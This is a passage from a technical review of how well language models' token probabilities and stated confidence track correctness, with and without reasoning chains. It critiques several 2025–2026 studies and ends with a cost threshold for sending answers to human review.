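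| Questions | Answer probability | Sampling consistency | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.710 → 0.231 → 0.120 | 0.525 → 0.264 → 0.223 | 0.709 → 0.314 → 0.538 |
| OK-VQA | 0.525 → 0.241 → 0.110 | 0.436 → 0.478 → 0.502 | 0.465 → 0.441 → 0.190 |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.450 → 0.123 → 0.357 | 0.107 → 0.434 → 0.455 | 0.380 → 0.409 → 0.112 |
| MathVista | 0.432 → 0.219 → 0.011 | 0.345 → 0.684 → 0.767 | 0.473 → 0.557 → 0.291 |

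On MathVista, the reasoning-trained model was right 80.3% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the model without reasoning, but its answer probabilities were little better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Temperature scaling can't fix this ranking.

Step-by-step prompting lowered the ratio for answer probability in all 16 combinations of four models and four question sets. It raised the ratio for sampling consistency in 12 combinations and lowered it in the four with pet breeds, where reasoning adds little to what the model sees. P(True) improved in six combinations and got worse in ten. This result is hard to interpret because in the reasoning condition the model also had to reason before giving its verdict, so the "yes" or "no" could become predictable from the text before it, just as the answer does.

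Calibration followed a similar pattern. Prompted reasoning raised the ECE of answer probabilities in 13 of the 16 combinations and lowered the ECE of sampling consistency in all 16. Sampling consistency was still poorly calibrated on the hardest questions, with an ECE between 0.28 and 0.54 on MMMU-Pro.

### Hiding the answer in the chain

Welch and colleagues argue that the answer's tokens become predictable because the chain has already determined the answer. In their MathVista test, the probability of the final answer rose over the course of the chain at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers. This cannot by itself explain why the ranking gets worse, because an equal rise for every answer would leave the ranking unchanged. The ranking gets worse if the size of the rise varies for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as how often the chain mentions the answer. Answers mentioned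 more often had higher probabilities, even among wrong answers alone. Longer chains went with lower confidence, so length doesn't explain the inflation.

To test the explanation, they masked every exact mention of the final answer in the reasoning chain and measured the probability of the same answer again. As a control, they masked an equal number of random tokens. The test covers only questions where the chain mentioned the final answer. The figures are rejection ratios for Qwen3-VL-8B.

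| Text before the answer | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Full chain | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Chain with the answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Chain with random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, masking the answer recovered about 94% of the loss. On MathVista it recovered about a fifth, probably because the remaining calculation can still determine the answer. Random masking also noticeably worsened the results on MathVista, so the test is harder to interpret there. On both datasets, the comparison with no reasoning is approximate because the model gave somewhat different answers without a reasoning chain.

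In a more extreme version of the experiment, the model reasoned and answered repeatedly in one conversation, on 200 MathVista questions. After the first round, the probability of the answer moved close to 1, because the model was mostly predicting that it would repeat its earlier answer.

### Where the answer becomes fixed

A program could try to avoid this problem by reading the probability earlier in the chain. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) examined how confidence develops in the text models gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B. They cut each chain after every sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability $p_i$ of the most likely first answer token after sentence $i$. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise, $p_i - p_{i-1}$.

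Every chain has a largest rise in confidence, so the evidence for a sudden jump is the size of that rise. In gpt-oss-20b, it was typically about 4.6 times the second largest, which suggests that confidence tends to jump rather than rise gradually. Depending on the question set, the jump came after 13% to 23% of the chain in Gemma 4 and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. The researchers kept only chains in which reasoning had raised confidence by at least 0.5 and dropped questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning, so the results describe only cases where the chain made a clear difference.

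They then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition mathematics problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers in the text up to the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, and when they changed 50%, it did so in 27%. When they changed numbers after the boundary instead, the figures were 95% and 72%. The two conditions are not symmetrical, because the model saw nothing after the damaged text in the first but still had the whole intact derivation in the second. The later text does have some effect, since changing 50% of its numbers altered the answer in 28% of runs.

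There is no obviously good place to measure token probability on either side of the boundary. Before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b sometimes assigned the highest probability to an answer that it later dropped. These answers had an average probability of 0.69 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. After the boundary, the probability stays high while the model keeps writing phrases of doubt and rechecking its work. Those phrases are weak evidence that the answer is still undecided.

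### A score over the whole chain

If the answer's tokens reveal little after reasoning, the tokens of the chain might reveal more. A method called DeepConf scores each token position by how concentrated the model's predictions are:

$$c_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln p_t^{(j)},$$

where $p_t^{(1)}, \dots, p_t^{(k)}$ are the probabilities of the $k$ most likely tokens. When one token takes nearly all the probability, the others have very negative logarithms, so $c_t$ is high. DeepConf averages $c_t$ over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and uses the lowest average as the confidence of the chain.

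Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, sampled 16 chains from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for each of 500 mathematics problems. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing correct chains from incorrect ones on the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems do not affect it.

| Ranking method | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest windowed confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
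| Shortest chain first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest windowed confidence, with length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Token count performed as well as the confidence score or better. After Mallappa removed the part of the score that could be predicted from length, the remainder performed indistinguishably from chance on both sets.

This is partly because the score is a minimum, and a longer chain gives a drifting signal more chances to reach a low point. Within single MATH-500 chains, the lowest average fell by 0.74 when the text considered grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. It fell by only 0.15 when Mallappa shuffled the same token scores, which removes slow drifts. The score can therefore drop just because the chain is longer, even if the answer is equally likely to be right.

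This finding comes from one small model. Only 31 MATH-500 problems and 96 GSM8K problems had both right and wrong chains to compare, and the 95% interval for the length-adjusted MATH-500 figure runs from 0.372 to 0.607, so a modest useful signal remains possible. Length is also a legitimate predictor of errors, but anyone proposing a token score for long chains should show that it predicts errors better than length, which takes almost no computation and needs no access to probabilities.

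### Stated confidence in reasoning models

Verbalized confidence seems to fare better. Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary tuned counterparts from the same four families of 32-billion-parameter models. All the models reasoned step by step, assessed their confidence and chose one of ten categories, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). The questions came from two factual sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, and four harder multiple-choice sets.

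They report that the reasoning models were better on every calibration metric in 33 of 36 settings. However, two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, have published results, including accuracy, that are identical to three decimal places on all six question sets. One row is almost certainly a copy of the other, so six of the 36 settings rest on duplicated data, and the tables don't show which model the figures belong to. The count also leaves out ECE on the multiple-choice sets. If we drop both models and include those ECE figures, the reasoning models are better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 20 of the remaining 24 settings.

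The factual questions are the most informative, because reasoning barely improves accuracy on them. Each cell below gives the ordinary model's result, then the reasoning model's.

| Reasoning model | TriviaQA: accuracy | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | NonambigQA: accuracy | NonambigQA: ECE | NonambigQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
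| GLM-Z1 | 81.4% → 82.4% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 | 64.0% → 57.0% | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| EXAONE-Deep | 71.5% → 68.7% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 | 51.1% → 45.2% | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 |

On NonambigQA, all three reasoning models had lower ECE than their counterparts despite being less accurate, so better answers can't explain the lower ECE there. The models were still overconfident, and R1-Distill-Qwen's stated confidence was rarely below 55%.

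The calibration gain depends on the response format. When the models wrote a plain probability instead of choosing a category, the reasoning model still had the higher AUROC in all eight comparisons (four pairs of models on two question sets). It had the lower ECE in all four comparisons on TriviaQA but in only one of four on NonambigQA. For GLM, ECE on NonambigQA rose from 0.217 to 0.306. For plain probabilities, the evidence that reasoning improves the ranking of answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it brings confidence closer to accuracy.

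### Which parts of the chain matter

To find out which parts of the reasoning help, Yoon and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to edit R1-Distill-Qwen's chains, then had R1-Distill-Qwen state its confidence after the edited text. One edit removed hedges such as "I think". The other removed alternatives, second thoughts and backtracking, leaving only the steps that support the final answer. Both edits started from chains without the closing discussion of confidence, so the second row of the table is the fairer baseline.

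| Text before the stated confidence | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE | NonambigQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the discussion of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No chain | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

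Reasoning explicitly about confidence made little difference. When the alternative answers were removed from the chain of thought, ECE was about as high as with no chain of thought, although AUROC stayed higher. This fits the idea that the model lowers its stated confidence when the chain of thought contains a serious alternative answer.

Removing the hedges made the model more overconfident but improved its ranking of answers. Yoon and colleagues note that on TriviaQA the model then gave almost only two confidence values, 95% and 65%, and they attribute the higher AUROC to this restriction. But AUROC gives half credit for ties, so using only two values does not automatically raise it. The two values must have separated right answers from wrong ones better than the wider range did. The model's own hedges may have been partly noise, lowering confidence in right and wrong answers alike. GPT-4.1's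 own knowledge may also have affected the rewriting, for example if it made doubtful statements firmer when they were true. A rewriting model that could not answer the questions would make a better test.

Non-reasoning models also benefited from imitating this style. When GLM-4 was given three of R1-Distill-Qwen's chains as examples, its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, while its accuracy barely changed (78.3% and 80.0%). ECE improved less for Qwen2.5 and EXAONE. Adding "Wait," to the end of a chain to make reasoning models continue did not reliably help, so length alone doesn't produce the effect.

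In the reasoning models, calibration mostly improved steadily over the chain, even though accuracy on these factual questions stayed fairly stable. Scalena and colleagues propose stopping the chain once the answer is fixed. They shortened chains by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy, but they measured answer probability, not stated confidence. Stopping there may keep the answer but cut some of the text that would have improved the model's estimate of whether that answer is correct.

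### Evidence that reasoning models are overconfident

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The models typically gave ratings above 85, even when wrong. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen because GPT-4 had missed them at least once, each model was right less than 40% of the time.

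This doesn't contradict Yoon and colleagues, who also found overconfidence. Mei and colleagues did not run non-reasoning versions of the same models, so they can't show whether reasoning increased or reduced overconfidence. They do compare their models with OpenAI's published result for the base version of GPT-4, but that result was measured from the probabilities of option letters rather than from verbalized confidence.

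In a more relevant experiment, they ran Claude and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Averaged over the question sets, more reasoning improved accuracy and calibration, although the abstract says that the models become more overconfident. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and ECE fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose a little and ECE rose more. That is plausible, since when a model never learned a fact, thinking for longer can only give it more arguments for a guess.

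The claim about growing overconfidence rests mainly on questions that the models got wrong at every effort level. ECE on those questions rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. When every answer is wrong, accuracy is 0 in every bin and ECE equals the average confidence, so the models' confidence in these persistent errors rose somewhat. Their confidence in right answers may have risen too, which would be an improvement. Without AUROC, we can't tell whether confidence in right and wrong answers moved closer together.

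Mei and colleagues also gave each reasoning chain to a fresh instance of the same model and asked it how likely the answer was to be right. Asking it to look for flaws improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA, but Claude became more overconfident. A neutral request to assess the chain slightly raised average ECE.

### A flawed test of reasoning budgets

In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (June 2026), Hiremath and Hiremath made the stronger claim that, beyond some point, more reasoning produces overconfidence. They wrote 47 questions with tempting wrong answers and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B with four prompts, which ranged from asking for no reasoning to asking for a thorough solution with checks. We calculated the mean confidence in the table by adding the published gap to accuracy.

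| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 98.1% | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 98.9% | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 98.4% | 0.245 | 0.015 |

The ECE values are impossible. Averaging absolute gaps can't give less than the absolute value of the average gap:

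$$\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m| \;\ge\; \Bigl|\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}(\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m)\Bigr| = |\mathrm{acc} - \mathrm{conf}|.$$

ECE must therefore be at least 0.493 with no reasoning and at least 0.245 with heavy reasoning. The paper's argument about how calibration changes with the reasoning budget relies on the impossible figures. The gaps between confidence and accuracy support the opposite conclusion, since overconfidence was greatest without reasoning and smallest with the most reasoning. Confidence stayed near its maximum, so the gap changed mostly because accuracy did.

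The study's design would be weak even if its arithmetic were correct. Only 574 of 1,368 responses contained a usable answer and confidence, and Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that unsure responses may have been more likely to be unusable. They tested the larger Llama 3.3 70B only without reasoning. Their theoretical model assumes that the first hypothesis determines whether the answer is right, which is hard to reconcile with accuracy rising from 46.1% to 73.9%. Reasoning can entrench an error, as the image experiments show for token probabilities, but this study provides no good evidence that larger reasoning budgets make stated confidence worse.

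### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model can also state its confidence before it starts to reason. The question is then a different one. Beforehand, the model can only estimate how likely it is to solve the problem, much like P(IK). Afterwards, it can judge the particular answer it has reached. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to give both numbers. If $c_i$ is 1 when attempt $i$ is right and 0 when it is wrong, and $\hat p$ is the share of right attempts at the same problem, the reward is

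$$R_i = c_i + F_i + \bigl[1 - (p_{\mathrm{before},i} - \hat p)^2\bigr] + \bigl[1 - (p_{\mathrm{after},i} - c_i)^2\bigr],$$

where $F_i$ is 1 if the reply follows the required format.

They compared this method with simpler ones on 1,000 mathematics problems. For models that give two numbers, the table scores the later one.

| Training | 7B: ECE | 7B: AUROC | 30B: ECE | 30B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
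| Format only | 0.208 | 0.644 | 0.137 | 0.609 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| Confidence before reasoning only | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| Confidence after reasoning only, scored on each answer | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| Both (CALIBER) | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

The second row qualifies the favourable results for reasoning models. Training on correctness alone raised accuracy but left stated confidence almost useless for finding errors. The 7-billion-parameter model was right 78.9% of the time and had an ECE of 0.211, the same as if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer. A chain of thought may contain information that a model could use to judge its answer, but this kind of training doesn't reward the model for using it.

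The 30-billion-parameter model that gave its confidence only before reasoning behaved like the invented channel A, with an excellent ECE and near-chance AUROC. Its Brier score was 0.143, about the same as the 0.142 it would have scored by always stating its accuracy of 82.8%. Confidence given before reasoning can still be informative, since the smaller model reached an AUROC of 0.681. Finlay and colleagues also found that this early confidence easily collapses to a few values during training, so they had to train it separately first.

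For the larger model, stating confidence twice had no clear advantage over stating it once afterwards on the mathematics problems. The benefit was clearer on TriviaQA, where ECE was 0.111 with both numbers and 0.144 with only the later one. The researchers also used the mathematics problems, but not TriviaQA, to choose which version of each model to report, so the mathematics scores are probably slightly too favorable.

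The difference between the two numbers shows how much a reasoning chain changes the model's confidence. On question sets outside the training data, the 7-billion-parameter model raised its confidence by an average of 5.0 percentage points when its answer was right and lowered it by 3.6 when it was wrong. These changes are in the right direction but small compared with the model's remaining overconfidence on SimpleQA, where it answered 5% of the questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.296.

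## Behaviour and internal states as evidence of what each channel reports

Token probabilities and verbalized confidence can disagree either because both measure the same thing inaccurately or because they measure different things. Recalibration can bring them into agreement in the first case, but it can't make them measure the same thing in the second.

### Why a good guesser puts all its probability on one answer

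Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that the probability of producing an answer and the probability that the answer is right are different quantities. Their example is a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time, and a model that guesses the next toss says "heads" with probability $q$. Its chance of being right is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q).$$

If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a model that says "heads" with probability 0.7 is right 58% of the time, while one that always says "heads" is right 70% of the time. Training for accuracy should therefore push the probability of saying "heads" to 1, even if the model's internal estimate for heads is still 70%.

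A base model completing the sentence "The coin landed on" has yet another target, which is how often people write "heads" there. People don't mention things in proportion to how often they happen. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention the colour of a yellow one.

Wagner and Abend propose asking for the probability itself, which they call second-order prediction. The accurate reply to "How likely is heads?" is "70%", so a model can answer accurately and report its estimate at the same time. On this view, tuned models' overconfident token probabilities are not a calibration failure, because they were never supposed to match accuracy. Wagner and Abend also object to studies that treat agreement among samples as a model's own uncertainty and then criticize its hedges for not matching that agreement. A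 model could reasonably give the same birth date every time and still add that it isn't sure.

The argument is sound for a model trained only to be right, but real training is less extreme. Preference training usually includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model. With such a penalty, the best policy has a known form:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model's probability for answer $y$, $r$ is the average reward for giving it, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Take questions with two possible answers, a calibrated starting model, a reward of 1 for a right answer and a $\beta$ of 0.1. We calculate that a starting probability of 0.70 becomes 0.992 and one of 0.60 becomes 0.917. Both are far too high, but they are still in the right order, and a temperature of 5.8 returns them almost exactly to 0.70 and 0.60. So the argument explains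 why tuned models' token probabilities are inflated, but it doesn't show that they are uninformative.

The case for stated probabilities is also incomplete, because we can expect a model to state its estimate accurately only if training rewards accurate statements. Most training doesn't. Finlay and colleagues, for example, rewarded their models only for right answers. Wagner and Abend accept that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated today, but attribute this to the models rather than the method. They may be right about what training could achieve, but that doesn't tell us which channel to trust in an existing model.

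### What models do after they state their confidence

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, by Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind, compares the channels by what they predict. The model first answers a question. In a separate prompt, it is given its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be right, either by choosing one of ten categories or by giving a number from 0 to 100. In a third prompt, it either shows the answer to a user or abstains. The first two prompts never mention abstention, so the model can't adjust its rating to fit the later decision.

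The main experiment used four models without reasoning, on MMLU-Pro and on SimpleQA questions made multiple-choice by adding wrong options. Kumaran recalibrated the option probabilities with temperatures of 3.4 to 7.8, fitted on separate questions. The recalibrated probabilities had an AUROC for correctness of 0.62 to 0.80. Verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68, excluding one case where the model gave nearly every answer a confidence of 100.

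The table shows the SimpleQA results for the ten-category ratings. The "decision" columns give the chance that an answer the model commits to has higher confidence than one it withholds.

| Model | Verbalized: correctness | Verbalized: decision | Token probability: correctness | Token probability: decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.560 | 0.786 | 0.623 | 0.765 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.533 | 0.796 | 0.663 | 0.635 |
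| GPT-4o | 0.587 | 0.707 | 0.742 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.557 | 0.653 | 0.734 | 0.673 |

In all four models, verbalized confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness. Across both question sets, the AUROC for the decision minus the AUROC for correctness ranged from 0.05 to 0.26 for the categories and from −0.06 to 0.14 for token probability. For GPT-4o, however, token probability predicted the decision better than the categories did and about as well as the stated numbers (0.842).

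Decisions to abstain were only loosely related to correctness. GPT-4o withheld 85% of its wrong answers but also 65% of its right ones, while Gemma 4 withheld 17% of its wrong answers and 14% of its right ones. The abstention prompt warned that some questions had no correct option and advised the model that it was better to be "safe than sorry". Removing that text lowered GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%, but the pattern in the confidence measures remained.

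### A threshold can produce the same gap

A channel that contains only an estimate of correctness can still predict a model's decisions better than it predicts correctness. Suppose a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated and takes the values 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 equally often, and the model abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.6. Confidence then predicts perfectly whether the model abstains, with an AUROC of 1, but its AUROC for correctness is only 0.71, because some answers at 0.9 are wrong and some at 0.5 are right.

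To test this explanation, Kumaran fitted a straight line that predicts verbalized confidence from token probability and kept the residual, the part that the line doesn't explain. Token probability served as a proxy for the model's evidence about correctness, so if verbalized confidence were only a noisy version of that evidence, the residual should predict nothing. The residual of the category ratings predicted the decision in all eight combinations of model and question set, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about the same as guessing. When Kumaran instead removed verbalized confidence from token probability, the residual still predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

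Kumaran concludes that verbalized confidence contains a separate signal of readiness to commit. But the test relies on the assumption that any noise enters only when the model states its rating. The model may instead form one partly mistaken estimate and use it for both the rating and the decision. If a wrong name is familiar, for example, the model might rate the answer "almost certain" and then commit to it. The error in that estimate would predict the decision but not correctness, as the residual does. The results therefore show that ratings and decisions share a component unrelated to correctness, but not whether that component is a disposition to commit or a false belief about being right.

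In several cases the residual's AUROC for correctness fell below 0.5, so higher residual confidence went with more errors. The paper treats this as strong evidence against the threshold explanation, but ties in the ratings may be responsible. If a model gives every answer the same rating, the residual is a constant minus a multiple of the token probability, so it ranks the answers in the reverse order of token probability. Gemma 4 came close to this on MMLU-Pro, where more than 98% of its stated numbers were 100. Its residual AUROCs were 0.215 for correctness and 0.177 for the decision, close to the 0.21 and 0.18 that result from reversing token probability's AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.82. Category ratings also have many ties. Ties lower both residual AUROCs, so they can't have created the residual's link with the decision, but they may hide some real information about correctness.

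The two channels also come from different contexts. The model gives its rating and makes its decision in prompts that show it "Your previous answer", while the token probability comes from the prompt where it first answered. Kim and Kang found that such changes of context can change how answers rank by confidence. Measuring P(True) in a later prompt would help separate the effect of the channel from that of the context, but the study didn't include this measure.

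### The same test in reasoning models

Kumaran repeated the experiment with four reasoning models and added two harder sets of questions, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Verbalized confidence again predicted the decision better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median difference of 0.16. Token probabilities were available for seven combinations, and verbalized confidence predicted correctness better than they did in four of those.

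| Model and questions | Token probability: AUROC | Verbalized confidence: AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, MMLU-Pro | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, SuperGPQA | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 235B, SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 235B, MMLU-Pro | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 235B, SuperGPQA | 0.56 | 0.64 |

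The study read the option probabilities 95% of the way through the chain of thought on SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, because a finished chain makes its own answer predictable. On SuperGPQA, that reading was close to chance for Gemini (0.52) because the model often hadn't settled on an answer, so the table uses a reading taken after the full chain. The token probability column therefore mixes several measurements, and a different reading point could change which channel performs better. The residual analysis is also less convincing for these models, because their token probabilities are a poor proxy for the evidence about correctness.

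### Changing confidence inside the model

Behaviour can't show what happens between an answer and a rating, so some researchers look at activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. Ghosh and colleagues used probing, which trains a simple classifier on these activations but can find information that the model never uses. Patching copies activations from one run into another and checks whether the output changes to match. Steering adds a fixed pattern, called a direction, to the activations and measures how the output shifts. Patching and steering show that changing the activations can affect the output, but not that the model normally produces its output that way.

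*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* applied steering to abstention. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 four-option questions, then received the same questions with a fifth option to abstain. It abstained on 56.6% of them, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. Its recalibrated token probability from the first round predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did, and GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when that confidence was about 77%. Verbalized confidence added independent information about abstention in all four models tested, although it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones.

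The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B toward low or high confidence. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest steering toward low confidence and on 7.0% under the strongest steering toward high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, although it answered nearly three times as many.

This effect is large, but it is less surprising given how the researchers built the steering direction. They contrasted questions on which the model strongly preferred its best answer to the abstain option with questions on which that preference was weak, so the direction includes the tendency to abstain as well as confidence in the answer. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to probability moving from the abstain option to the real answers. But the model abstains when the abstain option is the most probable one, so this measure nearly restates the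 outcome.

In the final phase, the researchers prompted each model to answer only if its confidence exceeded a given percentage. Models abstained more as the threshold rose, but with the original wording, Gemma 3 abstained less than 5% of the time at thresholds below 80%. The researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept the one with the highest abstention rate at a threshold of 100%.

Kumaran's later study derived a cleaner direction by contrasting answers with high and low verbalized confidence, before any mention of abstention, and removing the part shared with token probability. Steering Gemma 4 toward low confidence along the remaining direction still made it abstain more often. Steering along a direction specific to token probability also changed abstention, so both kinds of information can influence the decision to abstain.

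The study did not run this test on Gemma 3 because the two directions were too similar in that model. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was about 0.80, compared with 0.35 to 0.48 in Gemma 4. Whether the channels have separate internal sources may therefore depend on the model.

### When a model computes its stated confidence

A model could work out its confidence only when asked, or it could assess its answer right after writing it and retrieve that assessment later. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these possibilities, mainly in Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. It focused on the line break just after the answer and the colon after which the model writes its confidence. The model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't depend on a request that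 comes later.

Steering at the line break changed the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon had its strongest effect in layers 30 to 35, which suggests that the information moves from the line break to the colon. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

The researchers also swapped activations at the line break between questions. When a question with high stated confidence received activations from one with low stated confidence, the stated confidence fell, even though the text of the question and answer had not changed. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect. The activations at the line break must therefore contain information about confidence, not only about the content of the answer.

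Finally, they blocked the flow of information between positions. Preventing the colon from drawing directly on the question and answer had no more effect than a control. With a short prompt, preventing it from drawing on the line break changed the first token of the stated confidence in about 21% of cases. With the longer ten-category prompt, the same block had no effect, possibly because the information also travels through the more than one hundred instruction tokens in between. So assessment at the line break appears to be one important source of stated confidence, but not necessarily the only one.

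The study also found that six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10.0% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38.0%. Another analysis in the paper gives about 75% for the activations. A low shared percentage doesn't by itself show that token probabilities and stated confidence measure different things. Two readings that each correlate at 0.57 with the same quantity would correlate with each other at only 0.32 and share about 10% of their variance.

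The figure for activations is better evidence, because it shows that much of the remaining variation is systematic. In addition, steering and patching at the last token before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token, had no effect on stated confidence. Stated confidence in Gemma 3 therefore isn't simply a readout of token probability. Both channels still ranked answers fairly well on these trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.75 for the average token log-probability and 0.71 for stated confidence.

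Kumaran and colleagues found similar patterns in Qwen2.5 7B and partly in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. In Magistral, disrupting the line break alone had little effect, apparently because the chain of thought held the same information elsewhere.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) asked whether a model contains a better estimate of its accuracy than the one it states. They prompted the model for an answer, for an estimate of how likely it was to solve the problem, or for both. They trained one probe to predict how often the model answered a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another to predict its stated confidence.

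In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's output correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy. The directions of the two probes were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer. Kumaran reports a similar result for Gemma 4, where the direction that best predicted correctness and the direction that best predicted the later decision had a cosine similarity of −0.01.

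Perpendicular directions do not by themselves prove that two probes read separate quantities, because a model could store the same estimate in two places. If each probe read a different copy, their directions would be perpendicular even though their readings always agreed. The similarity between directions also depends on how they are computed. When Miao and Ungar subtracted the average activations of low-scoring cases from those of high-scoring ones, the similarity reached 0.26 with the prompt that asked only for confidence.

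With the prompt for both an answer and a rating, this similarity fell as low as −0.63, so the directions partly opposed each other. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that solving a problem disrupts the assessment of confidence. But in their printed prompt the rating comes before the solution, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written either. The instruction to solve the problem may have changed the activations, but written reasoning could not have.

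Just after the answer, probes of Gemma 4's internal states predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. This gap would be large in almost any model, because the decision follows from the model's own computation, while correctness also depends on facts the model may not have.

Miao and Ungar found the most direct evidence that stated confidence leaves out available information when they tested a repair on mathematics problems. They used the accuracy probe to estimate how likely the model was to solve each problem, then steered the model until its stated confidence matched that estimate. ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. The steered models were stating the probe's estimate, so they had not become better at judging themselves, but their activations contained a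 much better estimate than the one they normally stated. The method required labelled problems, access to the activations and an average over 50 stated ratings per problem, and Miao and Ungar tested it only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

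## Choosing a channel for abstention, review and monitoring

A confidence reading is useful only if it changes what happens to an answer. A system can show the answer, withhold it or send it to a person, and the costs of these actions determine how much confidence is enough. Suppose a wrong answer that reaches a user costs $L$, while a human check costs $c$ and always catches the error. Accepting an answer that has probability $p$ of being right costs $(1-p)L$ on average. This is cheaper than a check when

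$$(1-p)L < c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

If the loss from an error is $L = 10$ and the loss from a check is $c = 1$, the system should accept an answer without a check only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. If reviewers catch only a share $r$ of errors, the threshold falls to $1 - c/(rL)$, which is 87.5% when $r$ is 0.8.

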